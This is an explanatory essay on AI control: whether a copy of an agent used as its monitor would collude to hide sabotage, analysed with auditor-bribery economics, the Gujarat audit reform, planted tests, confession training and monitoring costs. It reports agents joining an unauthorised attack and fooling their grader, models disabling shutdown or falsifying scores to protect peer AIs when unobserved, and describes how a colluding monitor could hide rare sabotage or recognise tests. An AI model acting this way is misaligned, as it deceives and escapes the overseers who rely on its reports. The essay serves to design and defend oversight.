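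These objections are all reasons to lower q, the probability of collusion. Selfishness and differences in role and context make a copy less likely to share the agent's harmful aim. Training as a monitor raises r, which makes a copy that does share the aim less likely to stay silent. It's hard to say how much training raises r, because a monitor with a hidden aim could also flag harm throughout its training while it waited for a case it cared about.

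### Is collusion harder among many AI systems?

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that AI systems need not collude even if they are far more capable than people and nobody can trust any one of them. His argument is about systems that answer questions, which is close to a monitor's job. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later adaptation, lists conditions that make collusion easier and contrasting conditions that disrupt it. An agent with a single copy as its monitor compares with them like this:

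| Makes collusion easier | Disrupts collusion | Agent with one copy as monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Two participants |
| Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless everyone joins | One report ends it, but only one monitor can make that report |
| Similar participants | Different histories and opposing objectives | Same training, but different instructions |
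| Free communication | Few, limited channels | The monitor reads the agent's actions and usually can't reply |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can't easily observe | Depends on whether the copies remember earlier sessions |
| Common knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge of it | Both may know that companies use copies as monitors |

Small numbers and similarity are probably the two features that help collusion most, and a model and the copy that monitors it have both. Drexler recommends using many different systems that propose answers and criticise one another's, so that any one of them could expose a deception. If ten different monitors each had an independent 80% chance of staying silent about a harmful act, all ten would stay silent only about 11% of the time. Ten copies of one model could all stay silent 80% of the time if the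 aim that made one stay silent was present in all of them.

Critics reply that if 20 very capable systems could all do better by cooperating, they would probably find a way. Without exchanging messages, each could work out how the others reason, then cooperate with those that seemed likely to cooperate in return. Giving the systems opposing objectives might prevent this, but developers can't yet control a model's objectives precisely enough to make two models true opponents.

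Defenders answer that a general claim about clever systems isn't enough to dismiss a particular design. A system that considers lying has to rely on every other system to lie too. If one tells the truth, developers may withdraw all those that lied, so each has a reason to tell the truth first. Critics reply that systems able to predict one another would know whether any of them would tell the truth.

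Drexler's argument against collusion depends on having many varied systems, and a developer whose only monitor is one copy of its agent lacks both numbers and variety. Some people accept the argument for large, varied groups but expect collusion between two systems to become nearly certain as they grow more capable. That forecast seems too strong, since a capable system might have no harmful aim to share.

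### How AI agents have cooperated without instructions

The Hugging Face attack is the largest known case of AI agents cooperating without their developer's authorisation. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found a way to communicate. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that communicated, about 700 of which joined the attack. Around 95% of the attacking agents were instances of a single internal research model, so the cooperation was mostly between copies.

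Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, so they shared an interest in fooling the program they thought would score them. Most of their joint work served this purpose. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they believed it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

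Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which counts against the idea that each copy cares only about its own score. However, these sacrifices may have been smaller than they looked, because other agents often sought out volunteers who had little budget left and told at least one that it had no score left to lose.

Wijk and colleagues also describe one of the agents judging the activity malicious and refusing to take part. Those that did help may have done so partly because of their training, since a researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Some agents may also have taken requests from others as instructions.

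The incident shows that hundreds of copies can adopt a common goal within hours without any person giving it to them. None of these agents was assigned to monitor another, so the incident does not show a monitor covering for an agent. Their shared goal also came from the test they were all taking. Wijk and colleagues write that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, whereas a colluding monitor helps the agent by deceiving people.

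Experiments on shutdown come closer to a monitor's job. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, would protect another AI. The researchers told the models about their past dealings with the other AI but never asked them to protect it. All eight protected it in some way, for example by introducing errors into their work or disabling the shutdown process. They did so more for AIs that had been cooperative, and the highest rate was 99%.

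*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) repeated the main experiments on five of the models. In one task, a model scored 20 outputs from another AI against a benchmark. The researchers had designed the outputs to fail, and a failing score meant the other AI would be shut down. Some models gave it a passing score anyway. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that in some cases a model graded accurately when it thought people were watching and altered the scores when it thought they were not.

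These models gave false scores to protect another AI, which is much closer to collusion than anything in the Hugging Face attack. But the other AI had only done poor work, so the models weren't hiding sabotage. They were also preventing a shutdown, whereas a monitor's flag normally just sends an action to an engineer.

The stakes may be more similar for a copy than this suggests, because if engineers confirmed that an agent had committed sabotage, the developer might withdraw the whole model, including the copy that reported it. A copy might therefore stay silent to prevent the withdrawal, even if it did not want the sabotage to succeed. In that case, v would measure how much the monitor values avoiding the consequences of a report.

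The repeat experiments confirmed the direction of the original results but not their size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. According to an automated classification, in nearly all the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and justified going ahead, which makes the misbehavior closer to a deliberate choice than to a mistake.

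Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes openly refused the task instead, because they considered the shutdown unethical. Such a refusal is inconvenient for a developer, but it isn't collusion, because the developer knows the check didn't happen.

It's unclear why models protect other AIs. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) points out that Potter and colleagues define the behaviour by its outcomes, without claiming that the models have genuine social motives. Fortune (2026) reports several possible explanations: models may imitate the human instinct to protect others, have a general aversion to harming other agents, or show "something resembling AI solidarity".

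One result counts against solidarity as the explanation. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models in this test, protection of the human and the AI did not differ significantly. If a general reluctance to cause harm explains both results, a monitor might hesitate to report an agent for much the same reason it would hesitate to report a human programmer, even if the agent were not a copy of it.

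The same experiments tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models. The smaller ones tended to protect other AIs more, though the trend was uneven. The researchers suggest that smaller models may be worse at applying their safety training to new situations, but they did not test this. A weak, trusted monitor may therefore still fail to report another AI when it expects the report to lead to a shutdown.

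## What keeps an overseer who could collude honest?

Employers and regulators have long relied on overseers who might take a bribe, and economists have studied what makes them report honestly. An employer can pay for reports, occasionally send an honest outsider, appoint a second overseer, or plant tests among the real work. A developer can try all of these on an AI monitor. They carry over best when someone other than the monitor knows the right answer. They carry over worst when they depend on what the overseer stands to earn or lose, because a model has no wage and nobody can sue it.

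### An honest auditor who comes at random

In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarree (1993) built on Tirole's model of the bribable supervisor by adding a second kind of auditor. Shareholders employ a manager who knows things about the business that they don't. They can use an internal auditor, who costs them nothing but may collude with the manager, or an external auditor, who costs money but never colludes. For a developer, a copy of the agent resembles the internal auditor, and an engineer with time to investigate resembles the external one.

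In an invented example, the manager knows that this year's sales target is easy to meet, and keeping this quiet is worth €60,000 to him. If the internal auditor reports it, the manager loses the €60,000 and pays a €40,000 fine. He would therefore pay the auditor up to €100,000 to stay silent, and the shareholders would have to offer the auditor more than that to outbid him.

A larger fine gives the manager more to fear from a report, but it also increases the bribe he would pay to prevent one. With a fine of €140,000, he would now pay up to €200,000, and the reward that keeps the auditor honest has to rise as much as the bribe. For this reason, Kofman and Lawarree conclude that shareholders shouldn't aim for the greatest possible deterrence, even if auditing were free and punishments had no upper limit. They also find that auditors are useful only if their information is good and the manager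 is liable for large sums.

External audits at random weaken the deal from both sides. Let e be the chance that an external auditor comes and finds what the internal one hid. The internal auditor then risks a penalty, and the manager gets less for his bribe, because he loses everything anyway if the external auditor comes. In a simplified version of the problem, collusion doesn't pay when:

reward for reporting + e × auditor's penalty > (1 − e) × value of silence to the manager

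Suppose the shareholders offer no reward, a lying auditor loses €300,000, and silence is worth €100,000 to the manager. Collusion stops paying once e, the chance of an external audit, is above 25%. If an external audit costs €20,000, the shareholders spend about €5,000 a year on average instead of promising a reward of over €100,000. With the larger fine on the manager, e would have to exceed 40%. In Kofman and Lawarree's full model, the best contract may include random external audits.

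A trusted weak monitor could do part of the external auditor's job. It needs so little compute that it can read every action, and if it catches 60% of the harmful ones, then e is 60%, well above either threshold. But an agent that can identify the kinds of sabotage the weak monitor can't follow will choose those, and e will then be close to zero. People have to check for these cases themselves, and they can examine only a small share of them.

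The point about fines also applies to AI. A monitor that is a copy of the agent may stay silent to keep the agent from being withdrawn, and harsher consequences for the agent strengthen this motive. A developer could weaken it by making the usual response to a report mild, such as blocking the action and taking the agent off that task. A copy that wants the sabotage to succeed would still have that reason to stay silent.

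The threat of an audit also has to be believable. If everyone behaves because they expect audits, the audits find nothing, and the owner is tempted to save money by cancelling them. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) studied owners who can't commit to auditing in advance. They found that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can then be useless, and that even very stiff sanctions on fraud don't make such an auditor worth hiring. A developer can commit more easily than most owners by having software pick actions for people to review, whether or not earlier reviews found anything.

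### Paying for honesty that may already be there

Shareholders often don't know whether their auditor is corruptible. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, found that in this case shareholders may do better by letting dishonest auditors take bribes. A reward large enough to stop bribery has to go to every auditor who reports, including the honest ones who would have reported anyway.

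Suppose 100 auditors each find a fraud that will cost the owner €200,000 unless the auditor reports it, and each manager would pay up to €50,000 for silence. Rewarding all 100 auditors with just over €50,000 each for reporting would cost about €5 million. If 10 of them are dishonest, the rewards would prevent only €2 million of fraud, because the other 90 would have reported anyway. If 40 are dishonest, the rewards would prevent €8 million. The rewards are worth paying only if more than a quarter of the auditors are dishonest.

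Tolerating collusion also has a drawback, because dishonest auditors weaken the threat of punishment. Kofman and Lawarree show that this matters less as the punishment grows, and that allowing collusion is always best when the punishment is high enough. Suppose a manager has to decide whether to cheat before he knows whether his auditor will be honest. If cheating gains him €50,000 and only one auditor in ten is honest, a fine above €450,000 still makes cheating unprofitable on average, and the owner doesn't have to pay anyone a reward.

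A developer who doesn't know whether a copy would collude faces a similar decision about how much to spend on preventing it. But the argument for tolerance relies on the manager's uncertainty about each auditor. If 10% of human auditors are corrupt, a cheating manager will usually meet an honest one. Copies of a model that has a 10% chance of being willing to collude would either all collude or all refuse, and the agent, as another copy, may have a good idea which. A misaligned agent would then attempt sabotage exactly when its monitor would collude, which is when the developer's tolerance was a mistake.

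### Two corruptible auditors

Sometimes no honest outsider is available. The US tax service is not allowed to show tax returns to outsiders, so it has to choose its auditors from its own staff. Developers would be in a similar position if the agent's work became too difficult for any trusted monitor or engineer to follow.

Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, asked whether two identical auditors, both willing to take bribes, could keep each other honest. Suppose a factory owner sends two foremen at the same time to check on the worker from the earlier example, who would pay up to €60 to keep three free hours. Split between two foremen, that is €30 each. The owner pays nothing if the two reports agree. If they disagree, the foreman with proof gets €40, and the one who hid it loses €50. The table gives the gains of foreman A and then foreman B:

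| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | 0, 0 | 40, −20 |
| A stays silent | −20, 40 | 30, 30 |

Each foreman does better by reporting, whatever the other does. Splitting the bribe unevenly doesn't help the worker either, because each foreman wants at least €40 to stay silent and the worker has only €60 for both. The owner never pays the €40, since both foremen report. With a single foreman, the owner would have had to pay over €60 for every report, so the foreman would have kept everything the report recovered.

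A pair of foremen costs two wages, however, so when the first foreman reports nothing, the owner might send a second only some of the time. Kofman and Lawarree found that a harsher penalty doesn't make up for fewer visits if the foremen never learn who went first. When each foreman expects the other to take the bribe, neither expects ever to pay the penalty, so its size makes no difference. Suppose the owner sends a second foreman in a quarter of the cases. A foreman then has only a one-in-five chance of being the second visitor, who could earn the €40 reward, so he would accept a bribe of €8. The worker can afford to pay up to €48 each time.

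Always telling the later foreman that he is second doesn't solve the problem. He knows that his colleague lied, so he demands at least the €40 he could get for exposing the lie. But the worker can afford that if the first bribe was small.

The owner can prevent the deal by telling the second foreman his position only some of the time, without letting the worker know when. A foreman who knows he is second wants at least €40, while one who doesn't know will settle for less. The worker can't tell which he is facing, so he risks exposure if he offers the smaller bribe. If he always offers the larger one, he pays more than the free hours are worth. By the paper's formulas, an owner who sends a second foreman half the time, and tells half of those foremen their position, prevents the deal with a reward of €50 and a penalty above €130.

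The reward and the penalty work only if each auditor cares about his own gains. Two copies that want the same sabotage to succeed have no conflicting interests, so having them check each other achieves little. Even selfish copies might both stay silent if each treats its own choice as evidence of the other's. With the payoffs in the table, such a copy expects to do better by staying silent if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that both will choose alike. Raising the penalty from €50 to €230 raises that threshold to 89%, but no penalty works on copies that are certain they will choose alike.

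Kofman and Lawarree also assume that the auditors can't talk to each other, and they note that collusion becomes more likely when the same people meet repeatedly. A developer can keep two monitors from exchanging messages and wipe their memories between sessions. Using monitors from different companies would help more, since they are less likely to share an aim.

### Silence in the hope of future business

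Auditors can be lenient even if nobody offers them a bribe. In *Monitoring and Collusion* (Acemoglu, 1994), an auditor hides bad news because she wants the manager to hire her again. The threat of dismissal works only if shareholders would infer little from it, so it is most effective when the manager could have dismissed her for other reasons. An auditor who also does other jobs for the company is therefore easier to silence.

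This changes which remedy works best. An auditor has to earn more from this client than she could elsewhere, or she would not mind losing it. A bonus for accurate reports makes the client even more valuable to her, while the threat of a lawsuit makes it less valuable. Acemoglu concludes that a flat fee plus legal liability controls such auditors better than bonuses do, and notes that real auditors mostly work under this arrangement.

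Companies choose which monitors to keep. If the team that wants its agent to finish quickly also picks the monitor, it may drop the ones that raise many alarms, and each replacement will tend to be more lenient than the last. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the monitor has no goals of its own. The agent may also influence the outcome of a review. If it can start its own reviewer, or ask for another review whenever a change fails, it can keep trying until a reviewer approves the change.

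### The field experiment in Gujarat

The best field evidence on reforms of this kind comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state pollution regulator oversees about 20,000 plants. Since 1996, those with high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports readings to the regulator. The plants chose their auditors and paid them directly, at an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. This was well below the cost of taking and analysing all the samples, which suggests that auditors often didn't take them.

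Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform on 473 plants over two years. They randomly selected about half of the plants and changed their audits in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
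- Engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again at 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the 20% figure but not which readings it would include.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

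Auditors under the old system had mostly written down numbers that would attract no attention. For particulates, a form of air pollution, they reported only 7% of plants as over the legal limit, while the re-checks put 59% over it. Their readings clustered just under the limit, as the table shows:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
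| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so differences in auditor quality can't explain the drop. Some false reporting remained, though, as the cluster of particulate readings shows.

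Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mainly because of cleaner water. Part of this gap comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made most of the improvement. They risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

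Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay alone wouldn't stop side payments, for instance, and re-checks alone would do little while auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. Some separate evidence about paying for accuracy comes from the readings that auditors reported, which had been falling during the first year but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Because all the reformed plants switched at once, something else could have caused the jump.

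More frequent inspections alone achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report by the same researchers, describes another part of the project, which doubled government inspections at randomly chosen plants from about two to four a year. The regulator cited these plants for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers think the inspections had little effect because a plant would face a penalty only after several more steps.

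### Applying the Gujarat reforms to a monitor

Random assignment requires almost no resources, but the developer has to choose among different models, because it makes no difference which of several identical copies reads an action. Neither the agent nor the team responsible for it should have any say in the choice.

If a developer trains an agent and its monitor together and rewards both when the task succeeds, the monitor gains from the agent's success, like an auditor paid by the plant it audits. Rewarding the monitor only for accurate scores removes that stake, much as paying auditors from a central fund does.

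Gujarat's re-checks are harder to copy for AI monitoring because sabotage is much rarer than pollution. More than 40% of the readings in Gujarat were over the limit, so 100 re-checks at plants under the old system would have exposed about 29 false reports. In the earlier example, only 10 of the 10,000 actions were harmful. If a monitor hid all 10, engineers who re-checked a random 100 actions would have only about a 10% chance of coming across even one of them. Re-checking 20%, as in Gujarat, would mean reading 2,000 actions to come across about two harmful ones, and the engineers would still have to recognise the harm.

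Another way to check an overseer is to secretly create something it should report. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2012 theory by the economist David Rahman in which an employer secretly makes random changes and checks whether the overseer reports them. They didn't need to do this because pollution already varied enough. If an AI agent rarely does harm, its developer does need to create test cases, and can do so by planting known sabotage among the agent's real actions.

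### How many planted tests are enough?

Suppose a monitor is willing to hide sabotage but can't tell planted cases from real ones. Let t be the share of the bad items it sees that are planted. Staying silent gains the monitor v if the item is real and costs it L if the item is planted. Its average gain from staying silent is:

(1 − t)v − tL

Silence doesn't pay when this is below zero, so the developer needs:

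t > v / (v + L)

If v is 1 and L is 9, the developer needs more than 10% of the bad items to be planted.

Now suppose the monitor recognises a share d of the tests and never mistakes real sabotage for a test. It reports the tests that it recognises, which costs it nothing, so only the others can deter it. The condition becomes:

t > v / (v + (1 − d)L)

The table shows how quickly recognition erodes the deterrent when v is 1:

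| Tests the monitor recognises | Planted share needed if L = 9 | Tests per 10 real harmful actions if L = 9 | Planted share needed if L = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.1 | 1% |
| 50% | 18% | 2.2 | 2% |
| 80% | 36% | 5.6 | 5% |
| 95% | 69% | 22 | 17% |
| 100% | No share is enough | No number is enough | No share is enough |

These are shares of the bad items, not of everything the monitor reads. When real sabotage is rare, random re-checks are inefficient, but a handful of planted tests can outnumber the real cases. If 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful, six good tests would be enough to deter a monitor that recognised 80% of them.

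A monitor is harder to deter from hiding one very valuable act. If v were 100 for a chance to disable the developer's safeguards permanently, and L were still 9, the developer would have to plant over 92% of the items that looked like such a chance. The developer should therefore concentrate its tests on the kinds of sabotage that would do the most damage.

Airports use planted tests on baggage screeners. Software adds a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag, then reveals that the weapon was fake after the screener has decided about the bag. The rest of the image is real, so the screener has few clues that it is a test. The planted images also give screeners practice with objects they would otherwise almost never see, and let their employer measure how many they miss.

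A developer can likewise insert a harmful change into a real agent session instead of writing an artificial session around it. The tests have to be hard to recognise, since evaluation awareness would otherwise defeat them. Realistic tests also help because the monitor may mistake real sabotage for a test and report it. Deterrence depends on how common the monitor believes the tests are, whatever their true share. The developer can announce how common they are without revealing which items are tests, as with the 20% figure in Gujarat.

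### What can a monitor lose?

The calculation works only if L is above zero, and it isn't obvious what L could be for a language model. An auditor who fails a test may lose a bonus, a licence or a job. A model has none of these, but a developer can retrain it or stop using it. That matters to the monitor only if it has aims beyond the current session. A monitor that aims only for a good score in the current session loses nothing if the developer later stops using it, though it also has little reason to cover for the agent.

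The monitors that would gain most from long-term sabotage therefore also have the most to lose from being withdrawn. This helps the developer, but a model would lose little from failing a test if it expected to be replaced soon anyway, or if it expected its successor to share its aims.

Honest mistakes limit L as well. An honest monitor with a 90% catch rate would have only a 35% chance of surviving 10 tests if the developer withdrew it after a single miss. The developer has to look for a pattern of failures instead, so a single suspicious silence has little consequence for the monitor.

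A colluding monitor could exploit this tolerance. If it hid one harmful action in ten in addition to its honest mistakes, its catch rate would fall from 90% to about 80%, and the developer would expect about 20 misses in 100 tests instead of 10. Chance typically moves these numbers by three or four, so 100 tests would usually reveal the difference, but 10 would not. A monitor that hid one action in a hundred would be almost impossible to distinguish from an honest one by counting misses.

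Planted tests are useful even if deterrence fails. They can expose a colluding monitor that doesn't suspect it is being tested, and they measure an honest monitor's catch rate. Researchers have tried such measures on AI monitors.

### Training in place of pay

A wage influences people because they know what they will receive and act accordingly. Training instead repeatedly adjusts a model so that behaviour that earned a high score becomes more likely, and the adjustments usually stop once the model is deployed. A developer therefore can't count on a deployed monitor to report harm for the sake of a reward, because it no longer receives any. Rewards during training must already have given the monitor a disposition to report, which is the r in the earlier comparison between reporting and silence.

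It matters which reports training rewards, just as it matters which reports a human supervisor is paid for. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008), in *Bribery vs. extortion*, show that rewards which stop supervisors from taking bribes also tempt them into extortion, since a supervisor paid for unfavorable reports can threaten an innocent worker with one. They conclude that an employer may do better to allow some bribery but should never tolerate extortion. An AI monitor has no use for the worker's money, but if training rewarded every flag, it would learn to flag harmless actions too. Accuracy pay in Gujarat avoided this by rewarding readings that matched the re-checks, whether they were high or low. A developer can likewise reward correct judgments on actions it already knows to be harmful or harmless.

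OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to report its own misbehaviour in a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty. Nothing in the confession affects the main answer's score, so the model doesn't lose anything by admitting that it cheated.

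Four OpenAI researchers, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2026), compare this method to an "anonymous tip line" that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained. In the shareholders' example, this would mean setting the fine to zero. The model then risks nothing by confessing, so it has less reason to hide the truth.

Across tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. From OpenAI's definition, this appears to be a share of all cases, including those without misbehaviour. The model would then have failed to confess about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half the cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth. OpenAI attributes nearly all the failures to confess to genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't detected.

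In another experiment, OpenAI had a weaker model score both the answers and the confessions during training, so that the stronger model could learn to fool it. The weak judge rated the answers more highly as training went on, but a stronger judge found that they got worse. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures to follow instructions. This suggests that a developer whose only trusted model is weak may be able to use it to train a strong model to report honestly, even if the weak model can't assess the strong model's work.

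OpenAI suggests that confessions stay honest because telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a story that will convince the judge. It calls the work a proof of concept, done with relatively little computation and data, and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

The experiments tested whether a model would report on itself, not on another model. A developer could extend the method by asking a monitor, after each review, whether it had noticed anything it left out of its score. But OpenAI's explanation for the honesty applies less well to a monitor that colludes. A model that claims to have followed an instruction has to point to evidence in its answer, while a monitor can claim to have seen nothing wrong without inventing anything. The developer could make this lie harder by requiring the monitor to explain what each part of a change does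 and how someone might misuse it. To hide a hole in a login system, the monitor would then have to describe that code falsely, and an engineer or a trusted weak monitor could check the description against the code.

Immunity is also easier to grant in training than in real work. A developer that learns of actual sabotage will want to retrain or withdraw the model responsible, and a model capable of planning sabotage may expect this. If a model learned to confess only because confessing had no consequences, it might stop once it believed that a confession would lead to retraining or withdrawal. Most of the misbehaviour in OpenAI's tests was breaking instructions or taking shortcuts, so the model had little to lose by confessing. The results are therefore better evidence of how a monitor would report carelessness than of how it would report a plan it was part of.

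## What does each kind of monitor cost in useful work?

Planted tests and re-checks take up people's time, and the monitor itself takes up computing. Researchers summarise the effect of all these costs as usefulness, the share of the agent's unmonitored performance that remains once monitoring is in place:

usefulness = performance with monitoring / performance without monitoring

If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks on its own and 76 with a monitor, usefulness is 95%.

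To measure how a monitor affects useful work, the same agent should be run on the same tasks with and without it, with the same budget and time limit. Without a fixed budget, a count of finished tasks would miss the expense of a monitor that let everything through but doubled the computing bill. With one, the extra computing shows up as fewer finished tasks. Usefulness can also exceed 100% of the unmonitored agent's, because a monitor that catches the agent's bugs early may save more work than it takes up.

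### Where the costs fall

The strong monitor costs more to run. A copy of the agent costs as much per word as the agent itself, while a small model can be far cheaper. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a study of how chatbots refuse requests, put the cost of sorting 1,000 refusals into categories at about $10 with GPT-4o and half a cent with a small purpose-built classifier. The classifier agreed with human annotators about as well as the best large models did. But sorting refusals is a narrow task, and a model that small would probably miss most sabotage in code.

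The strong monitor also causes more delay if the agent has to wait for a verdict before each action. If an action takes 30 seconds and the strong monitor needs 15 seconds to read it, every task takes 50% longer. A weak monitor that reads ten times as fast adds only 5%. The company can let the agent keep working while the monitor reads, but a harmful action may then take effect before anyone sees the alarm.

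False alarms cost more with the weak monitor if it has to catch as much harm as the strong one. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the weak monitor caught 60% of the harm and the strong one 90%. To catch 90%, the weak monitor would need a much lower threshold, which would raise its false-alarm rate from 1% to almost 10% under the bell-curve assumption. The table adds invented prices: 1 cent per action for the weak monitor, 10 cents per action for the strong one, and €10 for the ten minutes an engineer spends on each alarm.

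| Monitor | Catch rate | Alarms | Computing | Engineers' time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, original threshold | 60% | 106 | €100 | €1,060 | €1,160 |
| Weak, lower threshold | 90% | 979 | €100 | €9,790 | €9,890 |
| Strong | 90% | 109 | €1,000 | €1,090 | €2,090 |

The strong monitor costs ten times as much to run as the weak one, but a system that uses it costs about a fifth as much overall for the same catch rate. Because the strong monitor is untrusted, the company has to keep checking that it is honest. If that takes 100 extra planted tests, and an engineer needs two hours to write each one, the tests cost €12,000. The company recovers this after about 15,000 actions, but may have to pay it again whenever it changes the model.

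If the company blocks flagged actions instead of having people read them, it can give the blocked work to a weaker, trusted model. Suppose this model succeeds at 60% of what the agent can do. Wrongly blocking 10% of the agent's work then reduces its output by 4%, and wrongly blocking 1% reduces it by 0.4%. This loss also occurs mainly with the weak monitor when it has to match the strong one's catch rate, and it grows as agents improve relative to the trusted models that replace them.

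### Checking in stages

A company can have the weak monitor read everything and the strong monitor read only what the weak one flags. Let the weak monitor cost 0.1 per action and the strong one 1. If the weak monitor passes on 5% of actions, the average cost per action is:

0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.15

Having the strong monitor check only what the weak monitor flags costs less than a sixth as much as having it read everything. If the weak monitor catches 85% of the harm and the strong one confirms 95% of that, together they catch about 81% (0.85 × 0.95).

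The weak monitor catches 85% of the harm here, up from 60% in the earlier example, because it flags five times as many actions. Flagging this many is practical because most of the false alarms lead only to one more reading by a machine. But the strong monitor never checks the 15% of harm that the weak one misses.

This arrangement still depends on the strong monitor not colluding, because the company stops an action only if both monitors flag it. A strong monitor that colludes can clear anything the weak one flagged, and the catch rate falls from 81% to zero. When people instead review whatever either monitor flags, the weak monitor's flags still reach them even if the strong one colludes.

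The company could instead send all of the weak monitor's alarms to engineers. A batch of 10,000 actions would produce 500 alarms, which would take engineers 83 hours to review and cost €5,000 at the invented prices. The strong monitor would read the same 500 actions for €50. Engineers reviewing that many alarms might recognise only 70% of the harm in them, and would then catch about 60% of all harm. In that case, checking in stages would catch more if the probability of collusion, q, were below about 26%.

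Engineers would spend less time if they read a random sample of the alarms that the strong monitor clears. Suppose it clears about 450 of the 500, including all eight or nine harmful ones. If engineers read 50 of the 450, they have a better than 60% chance of finding at least one harmful action. If they read 100 actions picked at random from the whole batch, as in the earlier example of re-checks, the chance would be only about 10%. Harmful actions are more common among the weak monitor's alarms than in the whole batch, so auditing the strong monitor takes far less reading.

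### How the threshold trades safety for usefulness

The next table shows how lowering the weak monitor's threshold affects this two-stage check. It assumes the agent itself uses 5 units of a fixed computing budget per action, and the company blocks every action the strong monitor confirms. The strong monitor wrongly confirms one in ten of the harmless actions the weak monitor sends it. If it reads everything, it wrongly confirms only about one in 40 harmless actions, because most look less suspicious than the ones the weak monitor picks out. The catch rates again assume bell curves.

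With 5% of actions passed on, the agent does 5/5.15 = 97.1% as much work for the same money. The company wrongly blocks 0.5% of that work, which leaves usefulness at about 97%.

| Share the strong monitor reads | Harm caught | Monitoring cost per action | Harmless actions blocked (of 9,990) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 0.11 | 9 | 98% |
| 5% | 81% | 0.15 | 49 | 97% |
| 10% | 87% | 0.20 | 99 | 95% |
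| 20% | 92% | 0.30 | 199 | 92% |
| Everything (no weak monitor) | 95% | 1.00 | 248 | 81% |

Raising the share from 1% to 5% catches 20 percentage points more of the harm and lowers usefulness by about one point. Raising it from 20% to 100% catches only 3 points more and lowers usefulness by 11. These catch rates all assume that the strong monitor is honest, and they fall to zero if it colludes.

A company still has to decide how much work to give up to prevent harm. Moving from 5% to 20% stops about one more harmful action per 10,000, but loses about 400 actions' worth of the agent's work. That is worthwhile if the harmful action would have wiped a customer database, but not if the damage would have taken an hour to repair.

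*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) examines the same trade-off for any pair of models in which the first can pass cases to the second. It plots the pair's error rate against the share of cases the second model handles. A developer with a fixed budget for the strong monitor can plot this curve for each of several weak monitors and pick the one that leaves the fewest errors at the share of cases the budget covers.

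### What screening costs in production

Anthropic has published detailed figures on how much useful work is lost to its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Detecting sabotage by an agent is a broader job than detecting dangerous requests from users, so a monitor for agents would probably reduce useful work more.

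Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of these classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, described that rise in refusals as not statistically significant. The second generation adds about 1% to computing costs, and it refused 0.05% of harmless queries in one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

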